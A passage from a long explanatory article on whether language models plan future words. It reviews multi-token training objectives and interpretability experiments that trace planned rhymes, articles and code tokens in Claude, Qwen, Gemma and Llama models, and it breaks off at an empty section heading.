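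They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Their nearest experiment to an everyday task was adding three-digit numbers, where the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. GPT-Mini learned faster when the answer was written in reverse, or when it couldn't see the earlier digits of the answer during training. Ordinary training was slower, a much milder problem than never getting past chance. Frydenlund, who didn't test stories either, calls the story conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because such small changes make the puzzle learnable.

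Stories contain hints, unlike the puzzle, where knowing that 9 leads to 66 doesn't make 31 any more likely to be the first node until the model has traced the rest of the path. Suppose that one in ten characters who attack a friend is secretly loyal, and that a hesitation, an easy missed blow and an odd remark are each three times as likely if the character is loyal as if not. If the hints are independent, all three together raise the odds of loyalty from 1 to 9 against to 3 to 1 in favour, or 75%. A model that tracks these odds can predict the next hint better, so its loss falls gradually as it learns to recognise the plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work, going back to Shannon, that finds language redundant enough to suit next-token prediction.

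*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) offers some experimental evidence that hints help. Its method inserts information about what comes later into the training text without changing the next-token objective. On path-star puzzles with five-node paths, this improved the models' answers even when they generated them in the ordinary way. People often include such hints in their writing too. A lawyer may state the desired ruling on the first page of a brief, and a plot summary may reveal that Bob is a double agent before it describes the attack.

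A 2024 study by Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues, which Bachmann and Nagarajan cite, found that reversing natural language made models' predictions worse. The puzzle becomes easy in reverse, so if most text were like it, reversal should have made the predictions better. Dependencies that run from right to left evidently don't dominate ordinary text. They could still matter at a few decisive points, such as the start of a plot twist, while barely changing an average over all tokens.

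Stories also allow more than one good continuation, unlike the puzzle, where a model that starts down the wrong path can never reach 66. A model that has Bob attack Alex for no reason can still add a convincing reason later, as human writers often do when they improvise. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for stories whose early events fit only one explanation, such as a detective story in which every clue has to point to the same culprit.

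## Training models to predict further than the next token

If scoring one token at a time keeps models from learning to plan, training them to predict further ahead should produce more planning from the same data. Researchers have tried several objectives of this kind, all of which require some part of the model to predict later text without reading the true words in between. In the carrot couplet, the loss on "rabbit" is close to zero once the model has read "like a starving". A model that has to predict "rabbit" after reading only as far as "His hunger was" has a much larger loss, which it can lower only by working out how the line might end.

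A model has to predict further than the next token when the words in between are hidden from it. Scoring several tokens as a group would not be enough, because by the chain rule, the loss on the next four tokens together is the sum of four ordinary next-token losses.

### Hiding the true answer

Teacherless training replaces every answer token in the model's input with the same dummy token but keeps the true answer as the target. The loss is

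−Σ over i of log P(answer token i | question, dummy tokens)

Bachmann and Nagarajan borrowed the method from work on faster text generation and used it to remove the copying shortcut from the path-star task. Trained this way, GPT-2 large solved four of the six kinds of puzzle, with at least 97.8% accuracy on each.

On puzzles with five paths, GPT-2 large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it learned to work backward. It also read dummy tokens when it answered, so it must have computed the whole path internally before giving the first node.

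But most attempts failed. GPT-2 large scored zero on paths of 20 nodes and on puzzles with 20 paths. The smaller GPT-Mini learned only the easiest puzzle, and the recurrent model Mamba learned none. These models couldn't even fit their training puzzles, because hiding the path removes the shortcut but also makes the easy nodes hard to predict.

The method also doesn't suit text with several good continuations. If a model predicts each hidden word of the couplet separately, it may combine the start of "like a starving rabbit" with the end of "a powerful habit". For such text, researchers mix teacherless training with ordinary training and let the model generate one token at a time.

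### Choices that come before the first word

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this mixture on tasks that have many right answers but require a hidden choice in advance. They give this pun as an example: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer presumably thought of "sneakers" first and then looked for two things that lead to it.

In their simplest task, a model learns which children belong to which parent from examples that list two children followed by their shared parent. It then has to produce new examples. The easy method is to choose a parent first and then pick any two of its children. But under teacher forcing, the model can identify the parent from the two children it has just read, so it has little reason to learn to choose the parent in advance. It must instead learn which children go together. With ten parents and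 100 children each, that means about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings rather than 1,000 parent-child links.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of a model's outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Adding the teacherless objective to Gemma, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, raised this share nearly fivefold on the sibling task and on a harder task about triangles in a graph. Models trained only on the next token mostly failed by repeating training examples. In a transformer with 86 million parameters, the gains were much smaller or absent. A diffusion model of similar size, which starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps, did up to five times better than a next-token model.

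The path-star task becomes easy if the model writes the path in reverse, but three of the four tasks in this study have no order that makes them easy. Next-token training did not fail completely, though. Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as data-inefficient and expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows.

They also found a remedy that leaves the loss unchanged. They put a random string, called a seed, before each training example and gave the model a new seed each time it generated an answer. An ordinary model makes its random choices token by token, whereas a seed gives it something random to base all its choices on before the first word. The researchers don't fully understand why this works. Without seeds, Gemma produced almost no valid original answers under either objective, so part of the difficulty on these tasks comes from how models make random choices rather than from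 the training objective.

The researchers also tested the teacherless objective on real text by training GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. At equal quality, the larger models' summaries were slightly more varied with this objective on one dataset, but the difference was not always noticeable on the other. The smaller models showed no gain in variety.

### Extra prediction heads

Developers can apply multi-token prediction to a whole pre-training run. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a transformer several output heads, small networks that all read the same hidden state. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. With n heads, the loss is

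−Σ over positions t, Σ for i = 1 to n, of log P(token t+i | tokens 1 to t)

After training, developers can discard the extra heads and generate text in the ordinary way. Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the shared part of the network for each head they added, to keep the comparison fair.

They argue that this loss puts more weight on words that decide what comes later. Suppose "like" is the only unpredictable word in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", because the rest follows from it. Under next-token prediction, the poet's choice affects only the loss on "like". With four heads, it affects ten loss terms: four predictions made at "was", three at "hunger", two at "His" and one at the end of the previous line. With n heads, such a choice affects n(n + 1)/2 terms, while a word that doesn't influence later ones affects n. But the extra weight can help only if the earlier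 text contains some clue to the choice.

The results were best on computer code. A model with 13 billion parameters and the extra heads solved 17% more problems on the programming benchmark MBPP, and 12% more on HumanEval, than a next-token model of the same size. The smallest models did worse with the extra heads, but the benefit grew with size.

These gains came from predicting only a few tokens ahead. Models with 7 billion parameters solved 30.0% of MBPP problems on the first attempt with one head, 33.8% with four and 30.7% with eight. The largest improvement was in a byte-level model. Predicting eight bytes at once (about three ordinary tokens in that data) raised its share from 19.3% to 32.3%.

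Models with 7 billion parameters gained little on natural language from predicting more than one token. Across six standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered the results slightly. Both improved summaries, but by less as the training data grew. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but behind it after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues reasonably object that multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model writes, but that doesn't explain the reversal in mathematics.

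One of their smaller experiments suggests why an advantage might disappear. They tested whether models could complete a made-up name that had already appeared in a story. Very small models learned this much better with two-token prediction, but the advantage vanished at about 100 million parameters, and better training text removed most of it at smaller sizes too. Training a model to predict further ahead can therefore help it learn a skill sooner, even when next-token prediction would eventually teach the same skill.

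### Predicting a summary of the future

On the path-star task, the extra heads give the model the easier practice that Frydenlund found missing from the original puzzle. Suppose the path is 7, 31, 18, 9, 66 and the model has only reached 7. Working back from 66, the first head needs three look-ups to find 31, the second needs two to find 18, and the third needs one to find 9. Huang and colleagues prove that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backward.

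The heads have to reach far enough, however. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on puzzles with two paths, where guessing succeeds half the time:

| Training objective | Paths of length 6 | Paths of length 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 45% | 45% |
| One extra head | 66% | 48% |
| Four extra heads | 97% | 48% |
| Summary of all later nodes | 100% | 100% |

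The last row uses their own method, future summary prediction. A single extra head predicts a summary of the text to come, so the loss is

next-token loss + distance between the predicted and true summaries

The simplest summary is an unordered list of the words in the next stretch of text. After "His hunger was", for example, the head might have to predict "starving" and "rabbit". But much of the later text is unrelated to the current sentence. When Mahajan and colleagues joined several independent groups of siblings into one sequence, word lists stopped helping when there were more than six groups.

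They therefore developed a learned summary of the later text. They first trained a second model to read text from right to left and predict the word before each passage. Its hidden state should retain whatever in the later text is relevant to the current word. The main model's extra head then learned to reproduce that hidden state, with the squared difference as its loss. In the sibling experiment, this sped up learning regardless of the number of groups, although next-token training eventually succeeded too.

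Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right, with up to 16 attempts at the programming and mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Next token | One extra head | Learned summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
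| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |

The learned summary beat next-token training on five of the six benchmarks, but its lead on MATH was within the margin of error. Its largest gain over one extra head was on MATH, where the extra head did worse than next-token training. Its second largest was on easy science questions, which require little planning. On HumanEval+, predicting one token further did just as well. The method also roughly doubled the computation, because the right-to-left model was as large as the main one. A next-token model given twice the computation might have improved too. At 3 billion parameters, next-token training and the learned summary were nearly equal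 on programming and on MATH.

Another experiment in the same study shows that a longer horizon is not better in itself. The researchers had the extra head predict a token drawn at random from the next 4, 12 or 32. As the range widened, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.9% to 62.1% and then 59.8%.

### Plans several sentences ahead

A legal brief requires planning over whole paragraphs, much further than a few extra heads can reach. Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, gave a language model a separate planner for this purpose. Their method has three steps:

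1. A program converts every sentence in the training text into a vector and sorts the vectors into clusters. Each cluster stands for a kind of sentence, which the researchers call a writing action.
2. The planner learns to predict the actions of the next several sentences from the sentences so far.
3. At each sentence boundary, the planner draws several possible sequences of actions. The language model reads them all while it learns to predict the next sentence with the ordinary log loss.

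The plans therefore come from unlabelled text, and they help only if they make the next token easier to predict. Mai and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with about 285,000 Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was 26.67 with an uninformative plan, 25.54 with an earlier planner that looked one sentence ahead, and 25.32 with ten possible plans that each covered ten sentences.

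The best version lowered log loss by about 0.05 nats per token compared with the uninformative plan, but by less than 0.01 compared with the earlier one-sentence planner. Most of the benefit of looking further ahead came within five sentences. The researchers also measured how closely the structure of generated articles followed that of real ones and found no clear trend as the plans grew longer. They consider this measure noisy. They expect larger models to benefit more, but did not test this.

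### What changes inside the model

Benchmarks can't show whether a longer objective makes a model compute further ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* addresses this by comparing small transformers trained with each objective. The researchers compressed the hidden states from the model's reading of the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, A. They did the same for the final hidden state before each token of the answer, B. They then calculated the mutual information

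I(A; B) = Σ over a and b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

This is zero if the two codes are unrelated, and it grows as the first becomes more informative about the second. If it stays high for tokens late in the answer, the model's processing of the prompt already carried information about how it would choose them.

On an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token, and multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly. On path-finding puzzles, it stayed high for later nodes under both objectives. With short paths, the prompt states carried more information about the second node to be found than about the first, as expected if the model works backward from the goal.

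The study also tested whether models keep alternatives open. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, with no nodes in common. For puzzles that the model solved, the researchers compared how much its prompt states revealed about the correct path it did not take and about the decoy:

| | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short paths: accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Short paths: unused path ÷ decoy | 7.6 | 6.3 |
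| Long paths: accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Long paths: unused path ÷ decoy | 1.45 | 1.82 |

Every ratio is above 1, so the models held more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. This doesn't necessarily mean they compared two options, because a search backward from the goal would find both correct paths anyway.

The researchers found no consistent difference between the objectives. But the next-token model's 60% success rate on long paths may involve little planning, since guessing among three paths, two of them correct, would succeed about 67% of the time. Multi-token training clearly helped on long paths, even though the internal measure hardly changed. The codes discard much of the detail in the hidden states, so they may miss what improved. It could also be a mistake to credit better answers to planning, since *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction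 and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model can improve its answers by learning new shortcuts. The study compared the two objectives only on artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how they differ on ordinary text.

### Why leading developers use it

Multi-token prediction is now common in large models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained with it. Its wide use is weak evidence that it improves planning, because the extra heads also make models generate text faster. The heads draft several tokens, and the main model checks the draft at once and keeps the part that matches its own predictions. In Gloeckle and colleagues' tests, this made generation about three times as fast.

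Teoh also identifies a flaw in the usual training method. Suppose an extra head at "hunger" has to predict the word after "was". The main head, which will have read "was", gives "like" a probability of 0.6, and the extra head can hardly do better than match it. But each training poem contains either "like" or "a", so each update pushes the extra head toward certainty about one of them. These pushes average out over many poems but add noise to every update. In symbols, if p is the extra head's prediction, q the main head's later prediction for the same position and x the actual word, the error signal splits exactly into two parts:

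p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part trains the extra head to match the main one, while the second is mostly noise. Teoh found that the second part interferes with learning, more so in larger models. Removing it improved next-token prediction, drafting speed and benchmark accuracy at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Some of the disappointing results on natural language may therefore be due to noisy training rather than a lack of useful information in later words.

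### Large gains on puzzles, small gains on text

*LightMTP (2026)* found the same contrast within one study. Its model predicts its own future hidden states instead of future words. The model beat one trained on next-token prediction by up to 10 points on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, but only matched it on general language benchmarks.

The large gains on puzzles confirm that the one-token objective can keep a model from learning to look ahead. If it did so to the same degree on ordinary text, longer objectives should have improved writing and reasoning much more than they have. They should also have helped more as they covered more tokens, but the best results on code came from predicting three or four tokens ahead. Most likely, ordinary text contains enough hints and easy practice for a model trained on next-token prediction to learn much of the lookahead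 that longer objectives reward.

However, we can't tell from the small gains how much that is. The gains would be small whether a model planned well with both objectives or badly with both. Most of the benchmarks also measure knowledge or short calculations, so scores would barely change if a model got better at preparing a rhyme or organising a brief. The matched comparisons extend only to 13 billion parameters, and Gloeckle and colleagues' gains on code were still growing at that size.

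Predicting further ahead also leaves part of the original criticism unanswered. The extra heads still predict human text from earlier human text, so the loss still doesn't reflect the effects of the model's own words. A more direct test would train two large models on the same text, one to predict only the next token and one to predict several, and then use steering to compare how much a planned "rabbit" influences the words before it in each model.

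## Evidence of planned words inside language models

The couplet about the carrot comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal computations as it wrote the second line, and found that it had "rabbit" ready before it wrote the line's first word. They had expected the model to improvise, with one set of computations pushing the last word toward a rhyme for "grab it" and another toward something that made sense.

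Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, with conflicting results. Some report planning in models with 1 billion parameters, while others find very little in models with 14 billion. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers define planning and test for it.

### The rabbit couplet in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's computation. It has 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a type of phrase. The researchers then traced which features activated which others on the way to a given word. For "rabbit", the trace had three steps:

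1. As Claude finishes reading "grab it", features for that rhyming sound become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for words that fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that make Claude output the word.

The same "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had activated a group of features that usually precede comparisons.

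The trace comes from a model that imitates Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers tested it by changing Claude's own features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, Claude wrote a line ending in "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

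These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, because one representation causes the later word and shapes the words before it. They also pass the test proposed earlier for ruling out ordinary word statistics, because the ending changed while the first line and its subject stayed the same.

The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an added word, Claude's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the added word overrode the rhyme, but Claude still wrote a sensible line leading up to it.

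The 70% figure measures how well Claude can write toward a word that researchers supply, not how often it chooses one for itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their imitation network may have failed to detect some plans, or Claude may not always make one. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The study is therefore strong evidence that Claude can plan a rhyme, but it isn't enough to estimate reliably how often Claude does so.

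Anthropic repeated the test on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt a hidden state from each version and added the difference between the two to Claude's hidden state at that one token.

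After the intervention, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced lines like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The result is better evidence of forward planning than of backward planning, because "His hunger was like a" fits a mouse just as well as a rabbit.

### From "accountant" to "an"

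Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so they have turned to models whose weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They started with the choice between "a" and "an", which Gwern had used to test GPT-3 from its outputs alone. They used 458 descriptions of occupations and objects that Claude 4 Sonnet had generated and they had checked by hand, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article was "an" for 105 of them.

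All five models usually got "a" right. The two smallest never chose "an", the 4-billion-parameter model sometimes did, and the 8-billion model did so more often. Only the 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. An inability to produce the nouns doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures, because even the smallest models produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct article.

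In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", just before the article. They activated features that promote "an", which in turn made the model output it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in two ways:

- **Removal:** Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned noun to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but only when it was "an".
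- **Amplification:** Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied those features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion models. Amplifying random features didn't help.

The noun features had little effect on predicting "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article by default. This fits the earlier estimate that knowing the noun reduces loss only slightly on average, but greatly in the rare cases that need "an".

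The model evidently relies on intermediate steps to get from the noun to its article. Otherwise, the vector for "accountant" might simply resemble the output vector for "an", so that amplifying one would raise the other directly. To test this, the researchers amplified the noun features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, and amplification did harm as often as good.

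The middle-sized models had parts of the same mechanism. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly chose "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many noun features active in both cases. So larger models retrieve the noun more reliably before choosing the article.

The results were weaker in Spanish, where nouns take "el" or "la". No model produced the less common "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and few features for the coming noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen also tested ten sentences in Chinese, which uses different counting words for different nouns. When they replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the smallest model produced the expected counting word in about 20% of cases and the largest in 52%.

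### Couplets in open models

Rhyming requires a model to look further ahead than choosing an article does. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

These models mostly seemed to rhyme without much planning. They showed little sign of a target rhyme when they began the second line. Near its end, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and made the model attend back to the first line for its rhyming sound. Amplifying those features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

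Hanna and Ameisen then intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for its rhyme sound and adding features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The effect is substantial, given that these models rhymed only 60% of the time without interference.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model complete each line while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the altered wording set up the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after the altered line than after the original. There was no clear difference, even though the wording had changed, and in larger models by more than random sampling would explain.

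The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes prepared for a short phrase. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features as the model wrote simple children's stories, it sometimes wrote phrases like "had a recurring dream" to accommodate the added word. But only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, stayed coherent, and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

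Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including other versions of Qwen-3. They used average differences between hidden states to steer the models from one rhyming sound to another, intervening at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

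To test for backward planning, the researchers have a model finish a rhyming line without seeing the line before it. For example, a model follows a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers remove the first line and the word "trick", then have the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". With "brick" gone, only the remaining words can suggest the rhyme. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words with other sounds appeared.

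The poem's subject could explain this result. A line that ends in "wing" is probably about birds, so the next line may lead to "sing" even if rhyme played no part in the model's word choice. The steered couplets help rule this out because their first lines don't change. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Across the models, steered lines led to their new rhymes about as strongly as unsteered lines led to their original ones.

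Steering could still affect the line's subject a little. Lines that end in "light", "night" or "bright" probably mention darkness and brightness more than other lines do, and the average difference between hidden states would include that. Even so, the test measures preparation more sensitively than Hanna and Ameisen's. They left the steering on while the model completed the line, so the model already had strong information about the new rhyme and the line's wording could add little.

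When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off, the model finished the altered lines with the original rhyme only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The difference may reflect some preparation, although they point out that the figure for the original lines is inflated because they selected couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

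Earlier studies relied on probes. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues decoded words several tokens ahead from a single hidden state. In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues decoded features of a model's upcoming response from its hidden states as it processed the prompt, and treated this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that information a probe can decode need not affect the output, and their swap of hidden states in the animal stories gave an example.

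Ma and Rui tested whether language models plan rhymes in advance. They trained one probe to predict the second line's rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, and another to predict it from the hidden state at the first word the model wrote afterwards. If the model prepares a rhyme at the line break, the first probe should be more accurate. In the Gemma 3 family, its advantage in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage.

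They then tested whether the models used this information. They took two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied hidden states from the second into a run on the first. The table shows how often the model then rhymed with the second version, when the researchers replaced the states in every layer at one position:

| Model | At the rhyming word | At the line break |
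| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only the largest Gemma relied on the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the state at "fright". Around layer 30 of 62, the information moved to the line break, mostly through five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. The other models kept attending to the rhyming word as they generated text. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines, but the gap between the largest Gemma and the rest is too wide to be due to chance.

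Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In all the other models, steering worked mainly at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers.

The position matters because "fright" is part of the prompt. Changing its hidden state in an early layer is a lot like giving the model a different word to read. If the model then rhymes with "fear", this shows only that it uses that word to set the rhyme, not that it has already selected "appear" or any other ending. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break is much closer to a plan, because "rabbit" isn't in the text yet.

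A model can prepare for a rhyme without choosing a word. If the sound of "fright" leads it to write "bathed in a golden", it has narrowed the likely endings to a small group that includes "light". Maar and colleagues measured this kind of preparation, while Ma and Rui examined only the final rhyme. So Ma and Rui's results don't contradict the finding that smaller models adapt the middle of a line.

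### Planning in computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested the carrot couplet on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted the model as planning only if they found a feature that met two conditions:

- It promotes a specific later word that isn't already in the prompt.
- Suppressing it changes the next token and at least one token in between, and makes the later word disappear.

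No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised, combining the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to".

They then applied the same conditions to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1, so the solution contains the expression `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma before this expression, eight tokens before the "1" itself. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the expression.

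This is weaker evidence than the rabbit experiment because suppressing a feature can remove a later word by leading the model to write a different program. Nainani and colleagues exclude outputs that turned into nonsense, but the model can also write a different working program for reasons unrelated to a plan. It is harder to add a chosen word and have the model build up to it, as Claude did with "green".

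The feature for "1" also raises doubts because it appeared in the model's first layer, at the word "sorted", where the model could have computed little about what the problem requires. The feature may reflect programmers' habit of sorting pairs by the second element. A learned association can still help a model prepare, but it involves much less reasoning than the word "planning" suggests.

### Why the studies disagree

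The studies of couplets changed different things inside the models and measured different effects:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for one word | The whole second line | Claude wrote toward the new word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for a rhyming sound | Whether the new line favours the new rhyme while steering continues | New rhyme, no clear preparation |
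| Maar and colleagues | Average state for a rhyming sound | Whether the line suggests the rhyme by itself | Some preparation in every model |
| Ma and Rui | The entire hidden state | The final rhyme | Only one model used the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for one word | The next word, the words between and the later word | Improvisation on one couplet |

The most important difference is between planning a sound and planning a specific word. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models toward "night" rather than the rhyming word "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering by sound did. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may develop only in larger models. That could explain why Nainani and colleagues found no plan for "habit" in a 2-billion-parameter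 model, while Maar and colleagues found preparation for a sound in models of similar size.

Maar and colleagues report that steering toward a different answer changes the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models, while Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an". Differences in the prompts may also help explain these results. Maar and colleagues used common nouns, such as "elephant" and "eye", and kept questions that at least two of three small models could answer. They began each prompt with two examples, one using "a" and the other "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example and used many less common nouns. A small model may therefore be able to choose the right article for a noun it has not yet written when the noun is obvious and the prompt has just shown that the article depends on the noun.

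The studies agree more that planning increases with model size than they do about the size at which it begins. Larger models generally rhyme better, respond more to steering and contain more readable information about coming rhymes. This fits the widening myopia gap in the larger Pythia models. But size doesn't guarantee a particular mechanism. Llama 3 70B hardly uses the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B relies on it. Differences in design or training must also matter, though nobody has identified which ones.

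Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to predict the later word and also learn what should come before it, which differs from task to task. Articles such as "a" and "an" occur far more often than couplets, so learning to match an article to a later word lowers the loss more than learning to set up a rhyme. They also suggest, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, that teacher forcing makes training reward planning less.

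### How far ahead, and by what mechanism

Most of these experiments show models preparing words only a very short distance ahead. An article comes just before its noun, and the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets comes about eight tokens after the line break. The clearest example in code also spans eight tokens. None of these studies showed, by changing a hidden state, that a model had planned the argument of a paragraph. Nicky Pochinkov and colleagues decoded the topic of a coming paragraph from the hidden state just before it, but this shows only that the information can be read from that state.

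Probes can usually read much less about upcoming words as the distance to those words grows. Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from a large collection of documents. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. They did much better on rhymes at a similar distance, which suggests that the models store information about upcoming words when the form of the text requires it.

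*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar decline in Llama and Qwen models that generated random samples. Their hidden states contained much less information about distant samples than about the next ones. The information increased as the models produced more output. The models may have settled on a plan, or the sequence may have become more regular, as with the model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

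Claude's two candidate rhymes don't show that it deliberated, because a model can represent both "rabbit" and "habit" without comparing the lines they would lead to. Even the perfect predictor described earlier would need information about several possible rhymes. To show deliberation, researchers would have to find that the model evaluates the result of each choice and uses that evaluation to select one, and none of these experiments tested for this.

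The evidence points to several specialised mechanisms. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyming sound into the second line. In the four couplets they examined, replacing the output of these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. The same heads contributed little when the model prepared an answer to a question, and a different head seemed more important for that task. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate circuits for articles and couplets in Qwen-3.

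A model can also have more than one route to the same result. When Gemma 3 27B writes the second line of a couplet, it normally draws on both the last word of the first line and the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either one alone, the model still rhymed and prepared its rhymes well. It failed only when they blocked both. This is a reason for caution about negative results, because an experiment that disables one route may leave another intact.

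One experiment suggests that a model can use the same planned answer to choose a verb and then to write the answer itself. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The prompt continued "Now there", so the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before it gave the number. When they steered it toward an answer of one, it wrote "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" in the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number, not just the verb. The effect was much weaker on most of their other questions.

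### What post-training may have contributed

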